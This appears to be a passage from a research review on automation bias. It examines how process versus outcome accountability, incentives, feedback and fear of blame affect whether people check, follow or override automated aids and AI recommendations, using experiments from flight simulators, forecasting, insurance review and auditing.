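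More recent evidence shows that paying people for accuracy doesn't always make them depart from a good rule. Neumann and colleagues asked 171 people, mostly students, to predict the first-year grades of applicants to a psychology degree. They gave participants a rule's prediction, based on school grades and an admission test, along with each applicant's personal statement, which added no useful information. People who could earn up to €5 for accuracy stayed slightly closer to the rule than unpaid participants. But when ranking the applicants, paid participants without training fell just as far short of the rule's accuracy as unpaid ones.

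This result may differ from Ashton's partly because participants were paid a few cents for each close prediction and didn't have to outdo anyone. That doesn't explain why it differs from the result of the honours task, where payment by the answer also made people depart from the formula. The newer effect was only just statistically significant, so it may not be a real exception.

Camerer and Hogarth's review includes a clearer exception. In an experiment by Siegel, Siegel and Andrews, people repeatedly bet on which of two lights would come on. The best strategy is always to bet on the more frequent light. Unpaid participants chose it 70% of the time, and those with the most money at stake chose it 93% of the time. People probably bet on the other light to relieve boredom, and did so less often when it cost them money.

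### Whether there is anything to check against

Extra effort improves decisions if it leads people to information good enough to reveal the aid's errors. Without such information, people who try harder just override the aid more often.

The difference can be worked out for yes-or-no decisions. Let *a* be the chance that the aid is right and *q* the chance that the person's own answer is right, and assume that they make their mistakes independently. When they disagree, the chance that the person is right is

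*q*(1 − *a*) / [*q*(1 − *a*) + (1 − *q*)*a*]

A person is right in more than half of her disagreements with an aid only when her own accuracy, *q*, is greater than the aid's, *a*. Someone who is right 80% of the time, working with an aid that is right 90% of the time, will be right in only 31% of their disagreements. If she sides with herself more often in those disagreements, she will do worse. This is why the generally distrustful user in the earlier 100-case example scored lower than the aid.

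A student in the flight simulator is in a much better position. The gauges were always correct, so even if she misreads them one time in 100, she will be right in 86% of her disagreements with an aid that is 94% reliable. The table applies the same reasoning to the other experiments.

| Task | Aid or rule right | What else people had | Chance that overriding is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flight simulator | 94% | Gauges that were always correct | 86% with one misreading in 100 |
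| Hotel reviews | About 50% | Their own reading, about as good as a guess | About 50% |
| Predicting honours | 70% | Nothing that improved on the formula | 30% |

This explains why accountability for accuracy could help the students while money hardly affected judgments of hotel reviews and made predictions of honours worse. Accountability and money need not work differently, since a bonus for accuracy might well have led the students to check the gauges too.

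People who are less accurate than an aid on average can still have excellent information about a particular case. A doctor should overrule a diagnostic program that is usually more accurate if the patient has just mentioned an allergy that isn't in the records. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (Ziadeh and Knoche, 2025) notes that experts can sometimes choose a treatment just by looking at the patient's data. But such cases are hard to recognise. The baseball fans also had relevant knowledge, and they overestimated how often it should outweigh the rule.

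Trying to avoid omission errors carries less of this risk. When the aid fails to announce an event, there is no advice to reject, and checking an accurate gauge can only help, apart from the time it takes. Extra effort should therefore reduce omission errors fairly reliably where good instruments are available, whether an interview, a bonus or a clear goal prompts it.

### What effort does and does not explain

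Effort directed by a goal can explain all the main results of the 2000 experiment, including those for the speed and tracking groups. It can also explain why accountable students in Shah and Bliss's combat task were less affected by a poor aid, since identifying targets for themselves took more work than following the aid. No experiment with an automated aid has yet shown a reduction in errors that clearly depends on having to answer to someone.

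The evidence that accountability does more than increase effort comes from tasks without an automated aid. In an experiment that Tetlock and colleagues describe, having to justify a judgment and raising the judgment's importance had opposite effects on overconfidence. If accountability only made people care more, both should have affected overconfidence in the same way.

Effort alone also can't explain why some of Tetlock's participants shifted their political opinions towards their partner's, because trying harder gives people no reason to move towards one listener's views rather than another's. It may not explain the extra lending in Wilkins's hospital game either, since the accountable players reported no more effort than the others.

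## Answering for the method or for the result

Students in the flight simulator put their effort into whatever the interview would cover. A manager who wants staff to check an automated aid therefore has to decide what to ask them about. She can hold them accountable for their method (process accountability) or for their results (outcome accountability). Psychologists have compared the two since the early 1990s, and for most of that time they thought process accountability was better.

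### What experimenters tell participants

According to *Hour of Judgment*, Sluga's doctoral dissertation on accountability, experimenters making this comparison usually tell the process group in advance that its members will have to explain their reasoning, in writing or in something like an interview.

The outcome group gets one of two different instructions. In some experiments, its members also have to give an explanation, but of their results. Chang, Cheng and Trotman (2013), for example, had people negotiate a sales contract and then write a report on whether their company would find the deal acceptable. In other experiments, the outcome group doesn't have to explain anything. Dalla Via and colleagues told people making an investment decision that their evaluation would depend only on how close they came to the best possible choice.

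Patil, Vieider and Tetlock (2014) point out in *Process Versus Outcome Accountability* that in several well-known experiments, the process group expected an interview, while the outcome group could only earn a bonus. A bonus alone is hardly accountability in the sense of having to justify oneself to someone. If the process group does better, the reason may be that its members expected to face an interviewer.

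Patil and colleagues suspect that the tone of the instructions matters too. Participants may feel that the researchers value their opinions if they expect an interviewer to ask about their thinking, but not if they will only receive a score. Changing a word or two can also turn a polite request for an explanation into a demand.

### Why psychologists preferred process accountability

People control the method they use, but the result also depends on luck. A doctor can order the right tests and still miss a rare disease, and punishing her for it seems unfair and teaches her little. Siegel-Jacobs and Yates (1996), in *Effects of procedural and outcome accountability on judgment quality*, compared holding people accountable for outcomes to shouting "get a hit" to a baseball batter, who presumably already wants one. They also thought that people feel less anxious if they know a defensible method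 will protect them, and that anxiety makes thinking more rigid.

The early experiments seemed to support this view. Simonson and Staw (1992) found that people who had to answer for their method put fewer additional resources into a failing project than people who had to answer for the result. Siegel-Jacobs and Yates had participants make probability judgments about other people's attitudes. In their first experiment, having to answer for the method improved calibration, so things participants called 70% likely were true closer to 70% of the time. In the second, it improved discrimination, so the probabilities participants gave differed more between things that were true and things that were not.

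Those improvements were limited. Hoffmann, Gaissmaier and von Helversen (2017), in *Justifying the judgment process affects neither judgment accuracy, nor strategy use*, note that process accountability did not improve overall accuracy in the 1996 experiments and led people to use irrelevant information more often. According to Sluga, the process group also looked up no more information than the outcome group. This is the most discouraging finding for anyone hoping that process accountability will make people check an automated aid, because checking consists of looking things up. Dalla Via and colleagues, who tracked people's eye movements, did find more searching under process accountability, so the evidence on this point is mixed.

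Sluga also notes that hardly any independent researchers have repeated the experiments that compare process with outcome accountability. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues (2020) tried to reproduce the result on failing projects and couldn't.

It is also unclear why process accountability would work. The only study that measured stress found about the same amount in both groups. Guidance isn't a convincing explanation, because the instructions that seemed to help were vague and gave people almost no guidance. The best-supported explanation is that people who expect to explain their method think more deliberately.

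The vague instructions also limit what employers can learn from these experiments. Patil and colleagues argue that participants think hard partly because they don't know which method the experimenter would approve of. Employees usually know the approved procedure, so they can follow it, cite it if something goes wrong, and avoid thinking about whether it suits the case. Sluga describes a later experiment by Patil, Tetlock and Mellers in which outcome accountability led to better performance when the official standard was wrong for the task.

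### Simple and complex judgments

De Langhe, Van Osselaer and Wierenga (2011), in *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance*, challenged the idea that process accountability is always better. In three studies, people learned to make predictions from several pieces of information. In elemental tasks, each piece adds or subtracts a fixed amount, as if every extra bedroom raised the price of a house by the same sum. In configural tasks, the effect of one piece depends on the others, as when a parking space is worth a lot in a city but almost nothing in a village.

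Process accountability consistently led to better judgments than outcome accountability in the elemental tasks, but not in the configural ones. De Langhe and colleagues attribute this to how people solve each kind of task. In elemental tasks, people can work out how much each piece of information matters, and expecting to explain their method helps them do so. In configural tasks, they do better by remembering similar cases, and expecting to explain their method doesn't improve their memory for those cases.

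Later accounts sometimes go further than the original abstract. Patil and colleagues write that outcome accountability improved performance in the configural tasks, whereas Hoffmann and colleagues report that the two groups were about equally accurate, which fits the abstract better.

Hoffmann and colleagues then ran two experiments of their own, with a control group instead of an outcome group. Participants judged how poisonous a bug was from the length of its legs, antennae and wings and the number of spots on its back. In training they made 250 judgments and learned the right answer after each. People in the process group had to justify 20 of these judgments in writing. The computer chose the 20 at random, so they didn't know in advance which ones they would have to explain.

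The first experiment gave 144 people a configural task, and the second gave 110 people an elemental one, where process accountability should have helped. Process accountability made no apparent difference in either experiment. In judgments of new bugs after training, the first experiment's results were between five and six times more likely if the groups didn't differ than if they did. The second experiment's results were about eleven times more likely if justification made no difference than if it improved accuracy. People didn't change their strategy either, although they became a little less confident just after explaining a judgment.

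The amount of information people put into their explanations had almost no relation to the accuracy of their judgments, with correlations of −.03 in the first experiment and −.16 in the second. A supervisor who read the explanations would therefore have had little chance of picking out the best judges.

This may be partly due to what the experimenters rewarded. A second person would see the bug and the explanation and try to arrive at the participant's judgment. The closer this person came, the better the participant's chance of winning a €50 voucher. A participant who wrongly believed that only the legs mattered could improve her chances by explaining this clearly, because the voucher did not depend on whether her judgment was right.

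Everyone in these experiments, including the control group, also earned money for accurate judgments. The experiments therefore come closer to testing whether explaining one's method adds anything when people already have a reason to care about results. They don't show that explaining one's method is useless for people without such a reason.

Hoffmann and colleagues suggest that earlier experiments favoured process accountability because outcome accountability made people perform worse. An experiment with only a process group and an outcome group can't show whether outcome accountability worsened performance or process accountability improved it.

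### Ten months of forecasting

In most of these experiments, people made their judgments in a single session. *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty* (Chang, Atanasov and colleagues, 2017) compared the two kinds of accountability over ten months, in a forecasting tournament sponsored by a US intelligence research agency. The 1,850 participants could answer up to 137 questions, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile before 1 June 2015, and could update their forecasts as often as they liked.

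All of them first learned a set of guidelines, which included finding out how often similar events had happened in the past. The experimenters then assigned people to groups at random. They told the outcome group that only accuracy would count, whatever the method. They told the process group that scores would depend on the quality of the forecasting process and that bad luck on a question wouldn't lower anyone's score. They told a hybrid group that accuracy and process would count equally.

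Half of the process score came from behaviour, such as how often people updated their forecasts, how many links they included in their written reasons, and how many news stories they opened. Accurate forecasters had done these things in earlier years of the tournament. The other half came from ratings that other trained forecasters gave the written reasons.

The researchers measured accuracy with the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the forecast and what happened. If someone puts 75% on an event happening and 25% on it not happening, and it happens, her score is (1 − 0.75)² + (0 − 0.25)² = 0.125. A perfect score is 0 and the worst is 2. The last column of the table converts each group's score into the probability that someone would have to put on the right answer to every yes-or-no question to get the same score.

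| Accountable for | Brier score of the group's average forecast | Same as always putting this on the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Process | 0.330 | 59% |
| Process and outcome | 0.297 | 61% |
| Outcome | 0.277 | 63% |

The gap was smaller for individual forecasters. The process group scored 0.018 worse than the outcome group, equivalent to about one percentage point on the same scale. That difference was only just significant and disappeared when Chang and colleagues measured accuracy another way. But the process group fell further behind on questions later in the season, as one would expect if the outcome group was learning more from its results.

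The outcome group had better feedback to learn from. Its forecasters received an accuracy score whenever one of their questions closed, about three times a month. Forecasters in the process group could see what had happened, but they didn't get their accuracy scores until the season was over. The outcome group's advantage may therefore come from the feedback and not from having to answer for results. In many jobs with an automated aid, people rarely hear whether a particular decision was right, so outcome accountability might do much less for them.

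The process scores also didn't work quite as intended. In every group, forecasters who reported using the guidelines more were more accurate, but the group with the strongest incentive to use them was the least accurate of the three. Perhaps keen forecasters already updated their forecasts often and read a lot of news, and rewarding these habits increased them without making forecasters keener. Deliberate gaming can't fully explain this, because the experimenters didn't tell participants exactly which behaviours they were counting.

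Process accountability did make people more persuasive. Other forecasters changed their minds 10.6% of the time after reading a comment from the process group, compared with 8.2% for the outcome group. Those who changed their forecasts improved by about the same amount whichever group had written the comment. The hybrid group was nearly as persuasive, at 9.9%, and its members were individually about as accurate as those in the outcome group. If an organisation needs people to share what they know as well as get things right, a mixture of the two looks better than process accountability alone.

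Chang and colleagues also compared outcome accountability with no accountability in a separate set of forecasters. The outcome group scored 0.282 and the no-accountability group 0.411, a much larger gap than any in the table. However, the no-accountability group received no training or feedback, and the researchers acknowledge that the two groups weren't well matched. Training probably doesn't explain the gap, because outcome-accountable forecasters did about as well without it, but feedback could.

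### Nine experiments together

Sharon, Drach-Zahavy and Srulovici (2022), in *The Effect of Outcome vs. Process Accountability-Focus on Performance*, combined nine experiments that directly compared outcome accountability with process accountability. On average, people did better under outcome accountability by 0.09 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from 0.21 in favour of outcome to 0.03 in favour of process. This looks like fairly precise evidence that the choice between them makes little difference to performance.

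The researchers' interval around the average is too narrow, because the experiments disagreed far more than chance would allow. The researchers attribute 96% of the variation between results to real differences between the experiments, yet their interval is about as wide as it would be if all nine had measured the same effect. By a rough calculation, allowing for the disagreement would widen it from 0.12 on either side of the average to about 0.6. The average could then favour either kind of accountability by a useful amount, and a new experiment could easily find a strong effect in either direction.

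Sharon and colleagues think task complexity explains much of the disagreement. In the six experiments with complex tasks, outcome accountability was better than process accountability by 0.48 standard deviations. In the three with simple tasks, process accountability was better by 0.96. They suggest that explaining one's method takes mental effort that people can spare only when a task is simple.

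The difference between the two sets is large, but three experiments are not many, and the results varied a great deal within each set. Two of the experiments, by Patil, Tetlock and Mellers, had people predict the performance of job applicants. Raters classified one task as complex because the job called for abstract thinking and the other as simple because the job called for orderly work. Sluga's account of this research suggests a different explanation, that the approved method suited one task and not the other.

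The list of experiments also contains mistakes. It gives one experiment 80 people in the outcome group and none in the process group, and gives another exactly the same group sizes as the forecasting tournament. The group sizes add up to 1,362 people, but the stated total is 1,080. These may only be copying errors, but they are a reason not to rely heavily on the exact figures. Siegel-Jacobs and Yates's experiments are missing because their paper didn't report the necessary numbers.

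Even if task complexity is what matters, it is hard to say which kind of accountability would suit someone working with an automated aid. Comparing one message with one gauge is about as simple as a task can be. But the raters counted a task as more complex if people had to coordinate several actions or adapt to changes, and a student who checks gauges while steering and following a map has to do both.

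### What the flight-simulator students answered for

The 2000 flight-simulator experiment is the best-known evidence that accountability can reduce automation bias. Its four accountable groups did not differ in whether they answered for their method or their result, so it is not evidence for or against psychologists' preference for process accountability.

| Students had to justify | What would count | Type |
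|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Whether their responses were right | Outcome |
| Response speed | How quickly they responded | Outcome |
| Tracking | How close they kept to the moving circle | Outcome |
| Overall performance | Not specified, so possibly how they worked as well as how they did | Mostly outcome, perhaps mixed |

All four groups expected to justify their results in an interview. The experimenters didn't tell any group that only its method would count, or ask any group to explain how it had checked the aid's messages. Students accountable for accuracy checked more than those accountable for speed because they had to answer for a different result, though the kind of accountability was the same.

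Making people accountable for accuracy improved their checking, so the experiment, if anything, supports outcome accountability. It doesn't support Kupfer and colleagues' suggestion that responsibility helps when it concerns how people decide and not the outcome. It doesn't refute the suggestion either, because people accountable for how they decided might have checked even more.

Outcome accountability was unusually likely to work in the simulator because students who wanted accurate results only had to look at the gauges. In a job where the information needed to check the aid is scattered or unreliable, people who want the right answer may not know where to look, so an instruction about method might be more useful.

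Chang and colleagues cite a 1999 flight simulation by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick as showing that outcome accountability made pilots better at improvising than process accountability did. That experiment, which Skitka describes in her NASA report, compared students with and without an automated aid and held nobody accountable. Chang and colleagues may have meant the 2000 experiment, but its participants were also students, and it had no process accountability group.

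No published experiment seems to have compared process with outcome accountability among people using an automated aid. Wilkins held players accountable for their strategies, which is process accountability, but the computer agent in the game gave no advice. Kupfer and colleagues told people to expect questions about their reasoning, but had no group that answered for results. The first of the two experiments planned by Dharanikota and Ilango concerns who is responsible for an AI tool's errors, which is a form of outcome accountability, but it has no process group.

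The closest evidence may be the experiment by Arkes, Dawes and Christensen on predicting honours, in which people paid for correct answers used the supplied formula less and did worse. Patil and colleagues treat the payment as a form of outcome accountability, and the departures from the formula as a sign that such accountability can encourage ingenuity, though ingenuity did not help in this task. A group that had to justify its method might have stayed closer to the formula, if only because following it is easy to justify. It would then have scored higher without checking anything.

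### Fifty recommendations

Suppose an insurance company uses an AI system that recommends which claims to pay, and a reviewer has to check 50 of its recommendations against the documents in each file. Her manager can judge her by a log of the checks she made, which is a simple form of process accountability, or by the mistaken payments that come to light later, which is a simple form of outcome accountability.

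If reading a file properly takes four minutes, a batch of 50 takes three hours and twenty minutes. Opening each file for ten seconds and ticking a box marked "verified" takes a little over eight minutes. The log contains 50 completed checks in both cases. The manager could record how long each file was open, but the reviewer could leave it open while she did something else. The manager could also require a written reason for every decision, but after a few files the reviewer would probably have a sentence that fits most of them.

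Judging a reviewer by mistaken payments avoids box-ticking, but when the AI is usually right, the outcome depends heavily on luck. The table shows a reviewer's chance of finishing the batch without a mistaken payment, assuming that every claim is equally likely to get a wrong recommendation and that every mistaken payment is eventually discovered.

| Recommendations that are wrong | Clean record if she checks nothing | Clean record if she catches 80% of the errors |
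|---|---|---|
| 6% | 5% | 55% |
| 2% | 36% | 82% |
| 1% | 61% | 90% |

With an AI that is wrong 6% of the time, like the aid in the flight simulator, a reviewer who approves everything will almost certainly get caught. With one that is wrong 2% of the time, she has a 36% chance of not getting caught, because that is the chance that all 50 recommendations are right (0.98⁵⁰). Meanwhile, nearly one careful reviewer in five will have a mistake on her record. If half the company's reviewers were careful and the other half checked nothing, only 69% of the clean records would belong to careful reviewers.

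In practice the company will miss some mistakes. If it finds only half of them, the reviewer who checks nothing has a 61% chance of a clean record, even with the AI that is wrong 2% of the time.

She can further improve her chances of a clean record by refusing claims. Companies are more likely to investigate a payment that looks wrong than a refusal, so refusing a valid claim may never count against her. If she refuses half the batch without reading it and approves the rest, she has a 60% chance of a clean record when all mistaken payments are discovered. This is under-reliance, but a manager who counted only mistaken payments would see it as careful work.

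A longer record reduces the role of luck. Over 500 recommendations, again with 2% of them wrong, a reviewer who approves everything will make about ten mistaken payments and a careful one about two. If the manager accepts up to five mistakes, 98% of careful reviewers will pass, but only about 7% of those who check nothing will. But a reviewer might need weeks or months to get through 500 claims, and the mistakes may take even longer to surface, which gives a reviewer who doesn't check time to settle into the habit.

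The manager could instead pick five of the 50 files at random and ask the reviewer what was in them. If the reviewer had skipped ten files, there would be a 69% chance that at least one of them was among the five. Unlike the count of mistaken payments, this check doesn't depend on how often the AI is wrong, so it works just as well with a very reliable system. The manager would need to have read the five files herself, because people can sincerely remember evidence they never saw, as the airline pilots did after the false fire warning.

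A reviewer who answers all the questions correctly may still have read the documents and then gone along with the AI. To find out, the manager needs files in which she already knows the recommendation is wrong. If the AI is wrong 2% of the time, a batch of 50 files contains one wrong recommendation on average.

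## When following the machine is the easiest choice to defend

Suppose the AI recommends that the insurance reviewer refuse a claim. She reads the documents and thinks the claim is probably valid, but refuses it anyway. She may believe that the AI is more likely to be right than she is. If she instead refuses because a refusal will be easier to explain than a payment, that is defensive deference.

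A reviewer may follow the AI because she trusts it or because she wants to protect herself, and the two look the same from the outside. One way to tell them apart is to change who will see her work while keeping the evidence the same. This should affect her decisions if she is protecting herself, but not if she simply trusts the AI.

### Comparing two mistakes

The reviewer protects herself by guessing what her manager will accept, imagining how each choice would look if it went wrong, and picking the one that would look less bad.

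Say she is 60% sure that the claim is valid. If she pays it and it turns out to be invalid, she expects 10 points of blame for ignoring a system that the company spent a lot of money on. If she refuses it and it turns out to be valid, she expects only 5, because she can say that she followed the system. Paying gives her a 40% chance of 10 points, or 4 on average. Refusing gives her a 60% chance of 5 points, or 3 on average. So she refuses, although she thinks refusing is more likely to be the mistake.

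More generally, let *p* be the chance that she is right when she and the aid disagree on a yes-or-no question. Let *O* be the blame she expects for a wrong override and *F* the blame she expects for wrongly following the aid. She defers when

(1 − *p*) × *O* > *p* × *F*

which is the same as *p* < *O* / (*O* + *F*).

| Blame for a wrong override, compared with wrongly following | How sure she must be before she overrides |
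|---|---|
| Half as much | 33% |
| The same | 50% |
| Twice as much | 67% |
| Three times as much | 75% |
| Six times as much | 86% |

Over 100 claims like this one, she would make about 60 mistakes by deferring and 40 by trusting herself. But deferring would bring her 300 points of blame instead of 400.

The blame she expects also depends on how likely a mistake is to be discovered. If only half of wrongly refused claims are discovered, the blame she expects for refusing a valid claim falls from 5 points to 2.5, and she would have to be 80% sure a claim is valid before paying it.

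Caring about the right answer reduces defensive deference. Suppose she would feel bad about any mistake, and so lose another 20 points. She would then lose 30 points for a wrong override and 25 for a wrong acceptance, so she needs to be only 55% sure, and she pays the claim. Defensive deference should therefore be strongest among people who care much more about blame than about the decision.

Unequal blame might also stop people from looking at the evidence. If the documents could never make the reviewer more than 80% sure that the machine is wrong, and she expects over four times as much blame for wrongly overriding it as for wrongly following it, then reading them could not change her decision. She has no reason to open them unless someone will ask her what they said.

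The inequality also suggests that defensive deference is unlikely when people are usually right to disagree with the aid. A student in the flight simulator, who can be right in 86% of her disagreements, would have to expect more than six times as much blame for a wrong override as for wrongly following the aid before deferring made sense. A doctor looking at an ambiguous scan might defer even if the difference in blame were much smaller.

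### Guessing what the audience wants

The evidence that people adjust their judgments to an audience comes largely from experiments on political opinions. Psych Safety summarises a 1983 experiment by Tetlock in which people who expected to justify their views to someone they knew to be liberal or conservative shifted their stated positions towards that person's, while those who didn't know their listener's views did not shift.

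In a 1989 experiment by Tetlock and colleagues, people shifted their stated views toward those of the partner they expected. On a seven-point scale, where higher scores are more liberal, people promised confidentiality averaged 4.80, those expecting a liberal partner averaged 5.48, and those expecting a conservative one averaged 4.36. People who didn't know their partner's views averaged 4.68, so they hadn't simply moved to the middle of the scale.

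These averages come from the people who wrote down their thoughts first, the only ones who shifted. This surprised the researchers, who had thought people might shift more or less automatically. People seem to have needed time to imagine how their partner saw the issue. If the same is true of automated aids, defensive deference is more likely in an office than in a cockpit, where a pilot facing a fire warning has little time to think about her interviewer.

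When the researchers adjusted for the thoughts people had listed, the shift shrank but didn't disappear. So some people may have partly persuaded themselves, while others were just being tactful. Tetlock, interviewed by Beck in *The Tricky Psychology of Holding Government Accountable*, describes "elastic-band shifts", in which people move towards an audience's view and return to their own once the audience has gone. An employee who has persuaded herself won't return to her earlier view, and if asked why she followed the AI, she will sincerely say she agreed with it.

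Accountability may not cause these shifts at all. In *Making raters more accountable for their performance ratings* (1993), a Virginia Tech thesis, undergraduates rated someone's performance, and some expected to justify their ratings to one of their professors. It included a control group for decision shifts, and its results raised questions about Tetlock's conclusions. People may move towards an opinion they have heard even if nobody will question them, perhaps because they assume the other person has good reasons.

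### Valuing a house for a lender

Aghazadeh and colleagues tested whether people rely more on an algorithm when they have to satisfy an outsider. They asked 410 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk to imagine they owned a house and estimate its value. Half were deciding whether to sell the house, an operating decision. The other half were stating its value on an application for a small business loan, a reporting decision because a lender would look at the figure.

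People made a first estimate, then received advice from either a property website's algorithm or a human estate agent. The advice was always 6% below their own figure. Some people also read that 90% of the adviser's estimates were accurate. The table shows the average weight people gave the advice, where 1 means adopting it completely.

| Adviser and decision | No accuracy rate given | Told that 90% of estimates were accurate |
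|---|---|---|
| Algorithm, deciding whether to sell | 0.53 | 0.65 |
| Algorithm, reporting to a lender | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| Human agent, reporting to a lender | 0.58 | 0.79 |

When no accuracy rate was given, people gave the algorithm considerably more weight if a lender would see the figure. Defensive deference would produce this result, since citing the website seems like a respectable answer to give a loan officer.

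If people had simply thought a lower figure was safer on a loan application, they should have moved towards the human agent's estimate as well as the algorithm's, and they apparently didn't. Without an accuracy rate, they gave the agent's advice a weight of 0.58 in reports to a lender and, judging by the published averages, about 0.57 in decisions about selling. This contrast between the algorithm and the agent is suggestive at best, because the researchers hadn't predicted it and, by a rough calculation, chance alone would produce one this large about 6% of the time.

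They had predicted that, in reports to a lender, the accuracy rate would increase reliance on the algorithm less than reliance on the human, and it did. Their explanation is that accountable people examine an adviser more critically and are less forgiving of an algorithm's mistakes. If so, pressure to justify a decision can also limit reliance on an algorithm.

The lender was imaginary, and people didn't feel much more accountable when applying for the loan than when deciding whether to sell. They rated their concern about justifying their use of the advice at 3.82 out of 7 for the loan application and 3.44 for the decision to sell. The experiment also had no correct value for the house, so it can't show whether the people who gave the algorithm more weight relied on it too much.

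### Choosing an adviser

People can also protect themselves earlier, by choosing where to get advice. In a second experiment, Aghazadeh and colleagues had 101 people prepare the same loan application and choose between the algorithm and the human agent. Fifty-four percent chose the algorithm when asked for an objective estimate, compared with 37% when asked for an accurate one. The difference fell a little short of statistical significance.

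Participants on the whole considered humans more prone to bias and algorithms slightly more prone to error. Some of those who wanted to be objective may therefore have chosen the adviser they thought more likely to be wrong. A manager who fears accusations of favouritism could likewise pick a hiring algorithm over a colleague's opinion even if she thinks the algorithm is more likely to be wrong. But the instructions gave people a goal and didn't make them more accountable, so the experiment doesn't show that accountability leads to this choice.

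Wanting to share the blame might lead to a different choice than wanting to look objective. A human adviser can take part of the blame, because a manager can ask her why she gave bad advice. Nobody can question an algorithm in the same way. Someone who wants to share the blame might therefore prefer a human adviser, although they could also hope to blame the company that made the software.

Psychologists have long recognised that accountable people may try to hand over a decision. *Coping with accountability cross-pressures* (Green et al., 2000) lists passing the buck among the low-effort ways of coping with accountability, along with procrastinating and leaving the situation. It is less clear that people choose automated advisers in order to pass the buck. Aghazadeh and colleagues didn't ask participants who would be responsible for a bad estimate. Matschak and colleagues' used-car experiment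 linked over-reliance with holding the AI responsible, but participants couldn't choose their adviser.

### Having to explain only disagreements

Jones, Brown and Wheeler (2001), in *The effect of justification type on agreement with a decision aid*, come closer to testing the inequality directly. They compared people who had to justify none of their decisions, all of them, or only those that differed from the aid's advice.

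Having to justify every decision improved performance when people had no aid, as it did in Ashton's experiment. When they had an aid, having to justify every decision neither improved their performance nor made them agree with the aid more. But having to justify only disagreements with the aid made people agree with it more in every condition.

The inequality predicts this if having to write an explanation makes overriding less attractive. Suppose a reviewer expects 10 points of blame for either kind of mistake, so she normally overrides when she is more than 50% sure the advice is wrong. If writing an explanation is as bad for her as another 2 points of blame, whether or not she is right, she will override only when she is more than 60% sure. A form that lets her accept the advice with one click but requires a paragraph to reject it could therefore encourage commission errors, even if the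 company introduced it to make her think.

However, people might follow the aid just to avoid writing. To separate this from fear of blame, an experimenter could have everyone write the same amount about every decision, but tell some people that a supervisor would read only their explanations of overrides. If those people still agreed with the aid more than the others did, the effort of writing couldn't be the reason.

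More agreement with the aid isn't necessarily bad. Jones and colleagues found partial support for the idea that people performed better when they had to justify only their disagreements than when they had to justify every decision. They recommend requiring people to justify disagreements if an organisation wants an aid to have more influence. That makes sense if the aid is better than its users and they override it too often, as people did in the datasets that Berger and colleagues pooled, but less sense if the organisation employs people to catch the aid's mistakes.

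### Auditors who answer to partners and inspectors

Auditors are good subjects for this research because they work for partners whose preferences they often know, and inspectors may later examine their files.

In Koreff and Perreault's *Is sophistication always better?* (2022), 84 auditors assessed whether a client had put a reasonable value on one of its business units (Accounting Today, *How good they think their tools are can impact auditor judgment*). The researchers had planted errors in the case that implied the value was too high. They told some auditors that the partner in charge thought earlier audits had been too sceptical, and told others that she thought they hadn't been sceptical enough. They also described the auditors' data analysis tool as either more or less sophisticated than others on the market.

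When the partner wanted less scepticism, auditors with the supposedly sophisticated tool gave more weight to evidence for the client's figure, but auditors who thought the tool was less sophisticated didn't. Koreff and Perreault conclude that the tool's apparent sophistication led auditors to expect a more favourable evaluation if they reached the conclusion the client wanted. When the partner wanted more scepticism, the tool's reputation made no difference.

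These auditors deferred more to the partner than to the tool, and the tool seems to have helped them justify doing so. This danger differs slightly from the one in the inequality, because an impressive tool could help people defend whatever their boss already prefers. The contrast needs confirming in a larger experiment, since each group had about 21 auditors if the groups were equal in size.

The risk of inspection can make auditors rely on data analytics either less or more. Audit firms have found that their staff are often reluctant to rely on these tools, partly because they worry that inspectors will second-guess the evidence. In *Enhancing Auditors’ Reliance on Data Analytics under Inspection Risk*, Cao, Duh and colleagues (2022) ran an experiment with auditors from the four largest firms, prompting some to think of ability as fixed and others to think of it as something people can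 develop. A high risk of inspection reduced reliance on data analytics in the first group and increased it in the second.

The auditors faced the same kind of inspector, so the inspector's views can't explain why the two groups reacted differently. Perhaps someone who thinks ability is fixed sees an inspection as a test of her competence and returns to familiar methods, while someone who thinks she can improve is more willing to defend a new method. In the inequality, *O* and *F* are the blame a person expects, so they can differ between two people with the same boss.

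Outside auditing, it is easier to show that people defer to machines than to show that they do it to protect themselves from blame. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, gave education experts a piece of student work with a deliberately inaccurate score, labelled as coming from a person or an AI. According to Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*, the more than 1,300 teachers who took part were significantly less likely to correct an unfairly harsh score if they thought an AI had given it. Some may have worried that raising a mark above a computer's would look like favouritism. But they may also have thought that the AI was a better marker, and the experimenters didn't vary whether teachers had to answer to anyone.

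### When the audience distrusts machines

If a reviewer expects more blame for wrongly following the aid than for wrongly overriding it, the inequality reverses. Suppose her manager thinks the AI is a gimmick and would blame her twice as much for wrongly following it. To minimize blame, she should override it whenever she is more than 33% sure of her own view, even when the AI is more likely to be right. Accountability would then reduce her commission errors but make her decisions worse overall.

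The best evidence for this comes from Almog (2025), in *Barriers to AI Adoption*, who hired 450 freelance workers to sort blurred photographs into 16 categories. They chose a category, saw the recommendation of an AI that was right 85% of the time, and could then switch to its answer. All knew that a human resources specialist would evaluate them and that a good evaluation could lead to another job at twice the pay. In the control group, the specialist would see only the workers' accuracy. The other workers knew that the specialist would also see how often they had switched to the AI's answer.

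| | Switching private | Switching visible |
|---|---|---|
| Images on which workers switched to the AI's answer | 30.5% | 26.2% |
| Accuracy before seeing the AI's answer | 55.3% | 56.1% |
| Final accuracy | 79.1% | 76.4% |

The falls in switching and final accuracy are both statistically significant. Workers whose switching was visible spent about two seconds longer on their first answers, but these answers were not significantly more accurate. The workers also became no better at telling when the AI was wrong. When Almog randomly cancelled 14% of the switches in the control group's results, that group's benefit from the AI fell to almost exactly that of the group whose switching was visible. The visible group behaved like the generally distrustful user in the earlier 100-case example, who rejects good and bad advice alike.

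Overriding the AI was usually a mistake here. Workers disagreed with it on 47% of the images, and it was about 30 percentage points more accurate overall, so workers were right in at most about one in five disagreements. Someone who accepted every recommendation would have scored 85%, well above the average in either group.

Almog explains the result with a threshold rule similar to the inequality. A worker should follow the AI when her confidence in her own answer is below

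the AI's accuracy − the penalty for relying on it

with the penalty measured in units of accuracy. If nobody penalises reliance, she should switch whenever she is less than 85% sure. If the audience rewards reliance, the penalty is negative and she should follow the AI even when she is surer of her own answer than that. In this rule, the audience reacts to her use of the AI even if the answer is right, whereas in the inequality it reacts only to mistakes.

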